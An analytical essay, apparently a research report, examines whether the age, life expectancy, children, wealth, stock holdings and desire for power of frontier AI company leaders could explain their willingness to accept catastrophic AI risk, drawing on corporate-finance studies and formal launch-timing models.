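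Founders still need to impress the investors who supply billions of dollars for computing power and the researchers who could easily work elsewhere. A founder who has spent ten years telling the world that building AI quickly is responsible could also behave like Prendergast and Stole's older manager, who won't admit a mistake. Not every AI leader has a secure job, either. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although he returned within days. The career theories fit Pichai best, since he is a 54-year-old professional manager working for founders who can outvote all other shareholders.

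The closest available test comes from small businesses. *CEO's Age and the Performance of Closely Held Firms* (Belenzon, Shamshur and Zarutskie, 2019) follows 157,996 companies in Britain, France and Italy from 2002 to 2012 and looks at how each one changed as its owner aged. Each company's main owner also managed it and held at least half the shares, so other shareholders could not dismiss the manager.

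Investment and sales growth declined as owners got older. Investment was 7% lower at companies with owners aged 35 to 40 than at those with owners aged 34 or younger, and 45% lower at those with owners over 59. The older owners' companies also earned lower returns, but they were more likely to survive. Companies with owners aged 18 to 25 were nearly one and a half times as likely to go out of business as those with owners aged 60 or older. Belenzon and colleagues think younger owners choose riskier strategies, which earn higher returns on average but fail more often.

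A struggling company might keep an old owner because nobody wants to buy it, so poor performance could explain the owner's age. To address this, Belenzon and colleagues predicted each owner's age from the typical age of founders in the same country and industry in the year the company started. That typical age should affect the owner's age today but not the company's current performance, and using the predicted ages produced similar results. Owners who stay also age at the same rate as their companies, so they adjusted for company age and found the same pattern among companies of similar ages.

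The results by industry give less support for applying the findings to AI. In a group of creative industries that included software and research, owners over 59 invested about 10% less than the youngest owners. Owners between 40 and 59 already invested 7 to 10% less, so there was little difference between middle age and old age. In high-technology manufacturing, the results did not support the prediction that ageing owners would hold companies back. The companies in the study were also small, with an average of 31 employees, and none could have caused a global catastrophe.

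Supervision may affect how much age matters. *How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* reports that companies with older chief executives had less volatile shares because they spent less on research and development. It also reports that this pattern disappeared at companies with more effective governance. If so, a leader's age should matter most where directors and shareholders have the least control over the leader, which would include several frontier companies.

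### Risk to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Nearly all of this research measures the risk that a company's owners will lose money. Share-price volatility counts sharp rises as well as falls. Takeovers can lose a lot of money, but most of the loss falls on shareholders who agreed to bear it. A company could score low on all of these measures and still harm people who don't own its shares, for example by poisoning a river.

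Research and development spending is an especially bad measure of danger in AI. Economists treat it as risky because the money may produce nothing, so a frontier company that doubled its research on controlling its own models would count as taking more risk. Releasing a model after two weeks of testing instead of two months might bring in revenue sooner and never appear in the accounts as a risk.

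Research on how companies treat outsiders is closer to the question. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, by Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, combined 420 studies. Most of the chief executive traits it examined were related to responsible conduct, such as voluntary environmental or charitable work, but the links with irresponsible conduct were less consistent. So even if a leader's biography helps predict a company's good works, it may be of little use in predicting dangerous conduct.

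Age may also change which risks a leader takes without changing the total much. *Who says you need a young CEO to conquer the world*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a study of Japanese multinationals. As their chief executives aged, these companies became less likely to operate in countries culturally distant from Japan, but they redirected their foreign expansion rather than just cutting it back. An older AI leader might similarly be wary of an unfamiliar kind of product but relaxed about a larger version of a familiar model, even though the larger model could be more dangerous.

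### Age, tenure, generation and founding

The other difficulty is separating the effect of age from that of time in the job. A chief executive of 45 has usually held the job for less time than one of 60, and new chief executives may invest too little while they establish themselves. Youth could then increase risk-taking while inexperience in the job reduces it. AI leaders don't fit the usual pattern anyway. Zuckerberg is 42 and has run his company for more than twenty years, longer than most chief executives.

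An executive's generation matters because early experiences can have lasting effects, as Schoar and Zuo's study of recessions suggests. A study that compares 45-year-olds with 60-year-olds in a single year also compares people who entered different job markets, so it may attribute to age a difference caused by the economy of the 1990s. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *CEO relative age at school entry and corporate risk-taking*, studied 2,595 chief executives of Chinese listed companies and found more volatility at companies whose leaders had been older than their classmates when they started school. Whether a child is born before or after the school cut-off date is close to random, so this is reasonably good evidence that some of an executive's willingness to take risks develops long before middle age.

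The most serious complication is probably that most AI chief executives are founders, while the older executives in these comparisons more often rose through promotions that reward people for avoiding mistakes. If AI leaders take more risks than the heads of banks or carmakers, the traits that lead people to start companies would explain the difference at least as well as age.

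## Lifespan, life extension and children

Young and old leaders would have different things at stake even if they had the same taste for risk. Suppose that advanced AI could cure ageing but might also kill everyone. A 75-year-old may die before a delayed cure arrives, while a 40-year-old has more time to wait for researchers to make the technology safer. If people were purely selfish, the young should therefore be more patient than the old. Critics of youthful AI leaders usually assume the reverse, and the studies of executives do find that younger ones take slightly more financial risk.

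### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through this trade-off mathematically. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

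In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, and otherwise raises a person's remaining years from L₀ to L₁, it increases their life expectancy when

x < 1 − L₀ / L₁

Bostrom's main example assumes people have 40 years left to live. If superintelligence stopped ageing, so that people of every age died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then be worthwhile at any risk of death below 97%.

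If the technology added only 20 years, someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Someone with 12 years left would accept up to 1 − 12/32, or 62.5%. These remaining lifespans are close to those of Americans aged 40 and 75, who can expect another 41.0 and 12.5 years according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

The gap between AI leaders and other chief executives is smaller. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 46 has about 33 years left and a man of 58 has about 23. For a gain of 20 years, the younger man would accept a risk of up to 37% and the older man up to 46%. For a gain of 1,400 years, both would accept almost any risk, so their ages would hardly matter.

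A selfish young leader might still build superintelligence. A selfish man of 43, Dario Amodei's age, would accept a risk of up to about 36% in exchange for 20 extra years of life. Amodei's own estimate of the chance of a civilisational catastrophe is well below that, at 10 to 25%, so such a man would build superintelligence if the only alternative were never to build it. The difference between young and old leaders matters much more if they can also choose to wait.

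### Launching now or later

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The danger starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. People die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

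If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, someone with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years. By the same formula, someone with 12 years left should wait about 1.3 years. If the danger starts at 20% instead, the person with 40 years left should wait eight months, and the person with 12 shouldn't wait at all.

The formula probably greatly understates how long young people should wait. It assumes a constant death rate, which is 2.5% a year for someone with an average of 40 years left to live. The Social Security Administration puts a 40-year-old American man's chance of dying within a year at about 0.3%, so waiting is far safer for him than the formula implies. With the real death rates of American men at each age, and a danger that starts at 20%, the best wait for a 40-year-old rises from eight months to about thirteen years, while a 75-year-old should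 still launch immediately.

In this model, impatience can make a person less willing to launch, because the danger comes at launch while most of the benefit is spread over centuries. Bostrom finds that with a 50% danger and no prospect of reducing it, a person who doesn't discount the future should launch at once, while someone who discounts it by 3% a year should never launch. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

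Bostrom acknowledges that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. A healthy billionaire of 42 therefore has one of the strongest selfish reasons to wait. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that if healthy people who are not very old always control the launch, each group might find its own reasons to postpone it.

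Another footnote explains that real leaders might not behave this way because some people might have personal reasons for speeding up the technology, including "glory, profit, influence". The model contains none of these. If the person who develops the technology first wins a far larger prize than anyone else, that prize could easily outweigh an interest in waiting.

### The age at which haste pays

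*Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) uses a simpler example, with made-up numbers, to show how age could affect whether a selfish person prefers speed. If advanced AI arrives in 3 years, it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If it arrives in 15 years, that chance is 5%. Either way, if it doesn't kill everyone, it has a 20% chance of curing all illnesses, including ageing. Mironov says that a selfish 30-year-old would definitely choose the later date, while a selfish 75-year-old might well choose the earlier one.

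The Social Security Administration table makes it possible to check this. A man of 42 has a 98.9% chance of living another 3 years, so his chance of seeing a cure by the early route is 0.989 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 15.8%. He has a 92.5% chance of living another 15 years, which gives him 0.925 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 17.6%, by the later route. The same sum for other people gives these chances of living to see a cure:

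| Age now | Men, AI in 3 years | Men, AI in 15 years | Women, AI in 3 years | Women, AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.9% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| 42 | 15.8% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| 75 | 14.3% | 5.8% | 14.8% | 7.7% |

The 20% chance of a cure is the same on both dates, so it doesn't affect which date is better. The early date becomes better once someone who survives the first 3 years has less than an 84% chance (0.80 ÷ 0.95) of surviving to year 15. This happens at about age 54 for American men and about 60 for American women.

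Sam Altman, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Liang Wenfeng are all more than ten years below that age, while Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk are close to it. The average head of a large American company is past it. If selfish concern for survival explained who wants to hurry, ordinary chief executives would want to hurry more than most of the AI leaders. Rich people also tend to live longer than average. If a billionaire's risk of dying were half the average at every age, the switch for men would come at about 63.

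The comparison leaves out how many years of life people would lose. It treats being killed in 3 years as no worse than living to an ordinary old age without a cure, which is wrong for a 30-year-old. Counting the lost years strengthens the case for waiting at every age. A 75-year-old man should then prefer the early date only if a cure would add at least about 20 years to his life. A 58-year-old man, who barely prefers the early date in the simple comparison, should then prefer it only if a cure would add more than 400 years.

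Mironov also assumes that the person does not care about humanity or their own children. The life table keeps death rates at their 2023 levels, although medicine might lower them without superintelligence. Real leaders also have rivals, so they cannot choose a date for the whole world.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He gives his age as 58, slightly past the switching age for men in Mironov's simple comparison, but he cares about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

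The omission matters a lot. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 20% chance of killing everyone is then as bad as killing a fifth of humanity for certain, if the only goal is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. The gamble is much worse for anyone who also wants humanity to have a future, because survivors of the certain disaster could still have descendants.

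Häggström's second complaint is that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy, who decides only about their own body.

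Bostrom has replied to similar criticism in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and so deserves study. The paper endorses no particular policy. Another critic there argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. The comparison seems misplaced to me because those generations had no such technology in sight, but it shows how little weight the calculation gives to future generations.

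One commenter defended Bostrom's focus by arguing that most people care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. The commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. If that is right, leaders who weigh mainly the interests of living people are fairly normal in this respect, though caring most about living relatives is very different from caring only about oneself.

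### Why children could change the calculation

For a purely selfish person, dying in a global catastrophe is no worse than dying of a heart attack, but for a parent it is worse because a heart attack would leave the children alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds this difference into a model in which people can offset their own mortality by having children, but cannot offset extinction.

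In their model, each person faces a yearly risk of death, m, and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction, M. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Someone who cares about their whole family line multiplies it by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving 1 − M. With invented risks of 2% for individual death and 1% for extinction, the selfish person discounts the future by about 3% a year and the family-minded person by 1%.

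This weakens the case for haste in Bostrom's and Mironov's examples, where the reason to hurry is that people will die while they wait. A 75-year-old who cares about the family line as much as about their own life loses far less by waiting, and would probably choose Mironov's 5% danger over the 20% one. Growiec and Prettner also consider a partial version based on genes, in which one birth doesn't fully make up for one death because a child carries only half of a parent's genes.

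Their main conclusion, however, is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient, because they are less sure there will be a future to save for. This gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would reduce the danger. That exception should apply to the leaders of frontier companies, who can do more than almost anyone to reduce it.

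Bostrom doubts that concern for family favours delay overall. Old people may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Amodei's account of his own life fits the wish to hurry for a parent's sake.

### What leaders say about death and long life

Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long illness. The disease killed about half of patients at the time, but within four years a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95% of them. In an interview with Big Technology (2025), Amodei said that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because his father died for lack of a cure that could have come a few years earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

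He was defending himself against critics when he told this story, so he had a motive to tell it, but his earlier choices support it. After his father's death he switched his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology, years before he worked on AI. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also told Big Technology that the loss had shaped his path. His father's death probably helps explain why delay seems harmful to him. It cannot explain why he called for a slowdown in September 2026, because it mattered no less to him then.

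Häggström suspects that Amodei is instead driven by glory and ambition, more than by money. He thinks Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI shows a man who sees himself as a kind of superhero. This guess about character, based on a piece of writing, is weaker evidence than a change of career.

Altman told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan. In 2013, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, backed the creation of Calico, a company that studies ageing. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund research that aims to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century.

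These investments suggest that the leaders value longer lives, but not that they want to rush superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, a treatment for ageing that arrives without superintelligence is a reason to delay superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would add no more to their risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now. By this reasoning, a leader who expected Retro to succeed would have less reason to hurry.

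Musk seems to have little interest in living for centuries, though as the oldest of the six chief executives he has the most to gain personally from an early cure. He is also the one among them who has argued against trying to live for a very long time. In a 2022 interview with Mathias Döpfner for Business Insider, he said that most people never change their minds, so society would be stuck with old ideas. He also said he wasn't afraid of dying.

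### Whether parents are more careful

Altman's first child was born in early 2025. That August, Smith (2025) reported a Bloomberg television interview in which Altman said fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities". People had told him they were glad he had a child because they thought he would make better decisions for humanity. It would be hard to show that they were right, because OpenAI's technology, finances and competitors all changed over the same period.

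Altman sounds more hopeful than afraid when he talks about his son's future. He told Fortune (2026) that his son will never know a world in which computers weren't smarter than him, but that this won't seem strange because "people are wonderfully adaptable". He and his husband were expecting another child later that year. A parent who expects things to go well may see no conflict between protecting a child and building AI quickly. Having children may give such a parent more to lose without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

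In The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025), Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, was asked whether technology bosses worry about their children's future. She replied that many of them choose not to have children because they don't expect the world to last much longer. She gave no names or numbers, and went on to talk about the more extreme parts of the AI community, so she may have been thinking of researchers as well as executives.

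Her remark doesn't fit the best-known leaders well. Zuckerberg has three daughters, Pichai has two children and Musk has at least fourteen. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, is putting off having children, but for nearly the opposite reason. He said on *The Shawn Ryan Show* in 2025 that he wanted to wait until devices linking brains to computers worked, because young children's brains would adapt to them best. If frontier companies do take unusual risks, a lack of children among their leaders doesn't explain it.

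The best-known evidence that children affect how executives run companies comes from outside AI. In *Shaped by Their Daughters* (2017), Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu found that large American companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9% higher on social responsibility, relative to the median company. The link was strongest for diversity but also held for the environment and the treatment of employees. Parents have little control over whether a child is a girl, so among people with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to random. Cronqvist and Yu also found the pattern when they looked at first-born children and at changes of chief executive, which makes selection a less likely explanation.

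This is good evidence that family life can influence a company, but it doesn't show that parents are more careful than people without children. The comparison is mainly between parents of daughters and parents of sons. Companies also earn higher social responsibility ratings for things such as hiring more women, which has little to do with how long they test a dangerous product. Zuckerberg has three daughters, but the study gives no basis for predicting how that would affect Meta's treatment of extinction risk.

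*Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Michael Dahl, Cristian Dezső and David Ross, 2012) tests the effect of fatherhood more directly, because it follows Danish chief executives before and after a birth. It found that male chief executives generally paid their employees less after having a child. The effect was smaller after the birth of a daughter than a son, and a first daughter raised wages. The fathers may have become more concerned with providing for their own families at the expense of other people's.

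Extinction is unusual because it would kill the leader's own children too, so a father could want to prevent it without caring about strangers. To slow down his company for his children's sake, he would need to believe that the danger was real and that slowing down would make them safer.

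## Wealth, shareholdings and the willingness to gamble

Very rich people can afford to lose a lot of money, but they gain little from a bigger fortune and have as much life to lose as anybody else. Wanting more spending money therefore doesn't explain well why a rich leader would risk extinction. Power, charitable plans and self-serving beliefs could explain it better. Wealth probably has more effect on how leaders treat the risk of smaller disasters, which they would expect to survive.

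### What the leaders own

The best-documented fortunes are at Anthropic. Its seven named co-founders each hold between 237 and 241 million shares, according to the final prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, so FutureSearch estimates that each founder is worth $23 billion to $24 billion.

Other published figures value the same shares at different prices. The $14 billion figure in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reflects the last private price, and the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) matches the listing price of $83. The price had fallen to $87.64 by the end of the third day of trading, and Dario Amodei had lost about $2.3 billion on paper in two trading days.

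According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a lock-up bars the founders from selling most of these shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end sooner, after the company's results for the third quarter of 2027, and it releases some shares after about 180 days. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing itself, or 1.4% of their holding, for roughly $280 million before tax.

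All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price, while the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion using the listing price. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders don't have to keep them. If Amodei kept his, he would still have shares worth about $4.6 billion at the first-day price.

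| Person | Fortune | Main assets | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $342 billion (March 2025) | Tesla and SpaceX shares | Forbes estimate |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $216 billion (March 2025) | Meta shares | Forbes estimate |
| Larry Page | $144 billion (March 2025) | Alphabet shares | Forbes estimate |
| Sergey Brin | $138 billion (March 2025) | Alphabet shares | Forbes estimate |
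| Liang Wenfeng | $44 billion ($36–56 billion) | About 80% of DeepSeek | FutureSearch estimate |
| Greg Brockman | $26 billion ($23–38 billion) | 2.5–3% of OpenAI | FutureSearch estimate |
| Anthropic's seven founders, each | $23–24 billion | Anthropic shares | Share counts from a filing, at the first-day price |
| Sam Altman | $3.4 billion ($2.8–7.0 billion) | Investments outside OpenAI | FutureSearch estimate |
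| Demis Hassabis | $1.8 billion ($0.7–4.2 billion) | Alphabet shares, part of Isomorphic Labs | FutureSearch estimate |
| Sundar Pichai | $1.1 billion (July 2025) | Alphabet shares and cash | Bloomberg estimate |

The 2025 figures are old, and Musk's is especially out of date because SpaceX has since listed its shares. FutureSearch gives no figures for Musk or Zuckerberg but says both are richer than anyone in its ranking.

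OpenAI and DeepSeek are still private, so their insiders' fortunes are less certain. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). That figure depends on private investors' valuation of OpenAI at $852 billion. Forbes puts his whole fortune lower, at $25.5 billion (Park, 2026, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*). Brockman also testified that he had put none of his own money into the company (Newsday, 2026).

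Altman is the exception, because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he described having a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. Most of his fortune comes from stakes in other companies, including about a third of the fusion company Helion. He could still profit from an AI boom, because data centres need huge amounts of electricity, which Helion hopes to sell. Hassabis's interests are mixed in a different way, because he holds an early stake in Anthropic, a competitor of his employer.

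### Why more money is worth less than a life

Wealth has two opposite effects on risk-taking. The first is to make rich people bolder with money. Losing $1 million would ruin most families but is about 0.004% of a $23 billion fortune.

It also matters whether a fortune is in one company or many. *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura, 2011) reconstructed the portfolios of large shareholders in European companies, and found that companies took bigger investment risks when their controlling shareholder had money in many other businesses. Most AI founders have nearly all their wealth in the company they lead. On this evidence, Liang and Zuckerberg have a strong financial reason to keep their companies alive, while Altman would lose much less money if OpenAI collapsed.

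The second effect works against gambling with one's life. Suppose that a year of life is worth

u(c) = 6 − 1/c

where c is yearly consumption, an ordinary person consumes 1, and death is worth zero. This is Growiec and Prettner's formula with θ at 2, plus a constant. A year of ordinary life is worth 5, and no amount of money can make a year worth more than 6. Someone offered a gamble between death and a richer life should accept it only if the chance of death is below

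1 − u(consumption now) / u(consumption after winning)

For a tenfold rise in consumption, this gives the following limits:

| Consumption now | Value of a year now | Value after a tenfold rise | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.9 | 15% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.99 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.999 | 5.9999 | 0.015% |

If an ordinary person spends $50,000 a year, the person in the last row spends $50 million a year and would accept only about a thousandth of the risk. Most of the leaders could afford to spend roughly that much or more. Even the $280 million that each Anthropic founder made in the listing would provide about $8 million a year before tax if invested at 3%, and someone spending that much would accept a risk of only about 0.1%.

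The reasoning comes from *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* by Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007). They argued that as people get richer, a third car or a bigger television adds less and less to their wellbeing, while an extra year of life remains valuable. Richer societies should therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive, and they projected that the best share for the United States would probably pass 30% by 2050.

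Jones (2024) applied the same idea to AI in *The AI Dilemma*. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. With θ at 1, people should run the technology for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33%. With θ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, and with θ at 3, they should never start.

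The choice of θ matters just as much for billionaires. If θ is 1 and ordinary life is still worth 5, an ordinary person would accept a 32% chance of death for a tenfold rise in consumption. Someone already consuming 1,000 would accept 16%, which is still half as much but no longer negligible. Some evidence supports a formula of this kind. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017) found in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death rises roughly in proportion to income, or more slowly in the United States. If θ were 2, that amount would rise much faster among the richest people, with the square of their consumption.

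But we can learn little from research on ordinary incomes about people who already own several houses. With θ at 1, going from $50 million a year to $500 million would have to improve a person's life as much as going from $50,000 to $500,000, which is very hard to believe. In the interview that Dina describes, Altman said that money used to motivate him a lot, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Money alone is therefore not a convincing reason for a billionaire to accept a 10% chance of dying. A leader who goes ahead probably either wants something else or thinks going ahead won't add much to the danger.

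### Disasters that the leader would survive

The argument so far applies only if the leader would die too. Most possible AI disasters would fall short of extinction, and wealth offers some protection against them. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down hospitals, a billionaire would be much less likely to die than a patient in one of them.

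The law also limits what owners can lose. When a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose their shares but don't have to cover the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyses this difficulty. The listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so if it caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 15% of the cost. Amodei would normally lose no more than the value of his shares, but he would gain from every increase in their price. The financial incentives are therefore lopsided when a disaster is large enough.

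Stock options create a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $100. If the share rises to $150, the executive makes $50, but if it falls to $50, they don't use the option. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) studied product safety at companies whose products the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. They found more recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options.

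This evidence is among the most relevant from outside AI, because a dangerous drug or contaminated food hurts customers as well as shareholders. It doesn't prove that options make products dangerous, because boards that want fast growth may both pay in options and rush products out, and a conscientious company may recall a product that others would leave on sale.

Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017) addressed the first of these problems in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* Many companies fix executives' pay for several years at a time, so the size of an option grant can jump on a schedule that has little to do with the company's current plans. A 10% larger grant raised the volatility of the company's shares by about 3 to 4%. Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, so the study supports the claim that options cause risk-taking but doesn't show that they harm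 customers.

Wowak and colleagues also found that the link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. Five of the six AI chief executives are founders, and most of their fortunes are in ordinary shares, which fall as well as rise. These findings suggest a smaller effect for them than for a typical hired manager. Musk is a partial exception, because in 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion if the company meets very ambitious targets. But that award depends on Tesla, and a different company trains his frontier models.

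The timing of share sales may matter too. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that companies slowed the growth of their research and equipment spending in quarters when a lot of the chief executive's equity vested, or became theirs to sell. Safety research costs money now and may bring in no revenue, so a leader about to sell shares might be tempted to cut it. If the founders' finances affect Anthropic's caution, signs might appear around May 2027, when the founders can probably start selling, or around November 2027, when the lock-up must end.

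Altman has ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, and *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he gave the demands of safety as a reason. He may well mean it, but waiting also costs him less than it costs Brockman, because he has almost no shares to sell.

### Private prizes and shared dangers

Gaining more power doesn't lose its appeal in the same way as gaining more money. Mironov imagines a button that summons superhuman AI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity. If it goes well, an ordinary person who presses the button gets only the prosperity, while a chief executive whose company controls the AI might become, in Mironov's phrase, "God Emperor of Earth". The executive therefore has far more to gain from taking the same risk of death.

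The utility formula shows how much a leader would have to value power to press the button and accept a 20% chance of death. An ordinary person should refuse however rich it would make them, because even limitless consumption is worth a risk of only 16.7%. For a leader who is already very rich, a year of life is worth almost 6 on the formula's scale, and power would have to add another 1.5 a year to justify the risk. That is one and a half times the difference between an ordinary income and limitless wealth. Some people may want power that much, though that is unusual.

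A successful launch also might not give the leader this power, because a government could take control of the technology, a rival could catch up, or the AI might obey nobody. If only one successful launch in ten gave the leader this power, the power would have to be worth 15 a year to justify the same gamble, which is two and a half times as much as the rest of the leader's very comfortable life.

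Competition makes leaders willing to gamble when the total danger is much higher. Mironov argues that if somebody is going to take the gamble anyway, every leader would prefer to be the one who does. Acting alone, a rich leader who values winning at only 0.1 a year would refuse any gamble with more than a 1.6% chance of death. But if a rival is about to take a gamble with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the same leader would join in even if that raised the total danger to 11.5%. A fairly mild wish for power is therefore enough to keep leaders in a race if they are sure it will continue without them.

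There is some direct evidence that leaders think about power. Altman said he works because the job is interesting and has impact, and to leave a mark. When the interviewer asked whether he did it for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". OpenAI's founders worried about one another's motives as early as 2017. In an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the terms he proposed could let him become a dictator, and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The email also shows that two founders objected to giving one person that much power.

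The Anthropic founders could donate 80% of their equity and still keep their joint voting control, because that control comes from a special share with no economic value.

### Charitable plans

The argument that extra money is worth little to a billionaire applies only to those who will spend it on themselves. If a donor's first billion dollars buys malaria nets for one group of children and the next billion buys them for another, the second billion is worth almost as much as the first. Such a donor could sensibly take financial risks that would make no sense for someone spending only on themselves.

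Anthropic has tied charity unusually closely to its share price. Canelakes reports that the company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, and the next threshold is about $124.50 a share. A 42% rise in the share price could therefore roughly double the fund's value. Someone at Anthropic who cared only about charity would have a good reason to want the company to grow quickly.

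But this reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because a catastrophe would kill the people the charity was meant to help. Suppose Amodei gives away 80% of his shares and each $5,000 saves a life, which is close to the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best programmes. At the first-day price, the gift would save about 3.7 million people. A tenfold rise in the share price would let him save another 33 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction would kill about as many people on average. Even on the generous assumption that a charity could spend that much money equally well, an impartial donor should not accept a higher risk for the sake of the donations. The technology itself might save far more people than the donations, which is a much better argument for taking the risk, but it applies equally to a leader with no money.

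Some donors have accepted the gamble anyway. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was an early investor in Anthropic, said he was making money to give it away. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing. Each round raises the expected number of people by 2%, but the chance that anyone is left after ten rounds is about 0.1%. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. He is only one person, but his case shows that someone who plans to give his money away may still take large risks.

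### Being paid to believe

A leader who underestimates the danger may gamble without any unusual wish for power, and money may contribute to that mistake. In an experiment for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident and had them bargain over compensation, one as the injured person and the other as the defendant. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side while reading apparently changed what they noticed or remembered.

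Self-serving beliefs can survive even when people's own money is at risk. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, looked at the homes that bankers bought before the financial crisis of 2008. These bankers turned mortgages into securities, so they should have been well placed to see trouble coming. Yet they seem to have believed in what their employers were selling, because they didn't sell their homes early or delay buying, and some groups bought more property near the peak.

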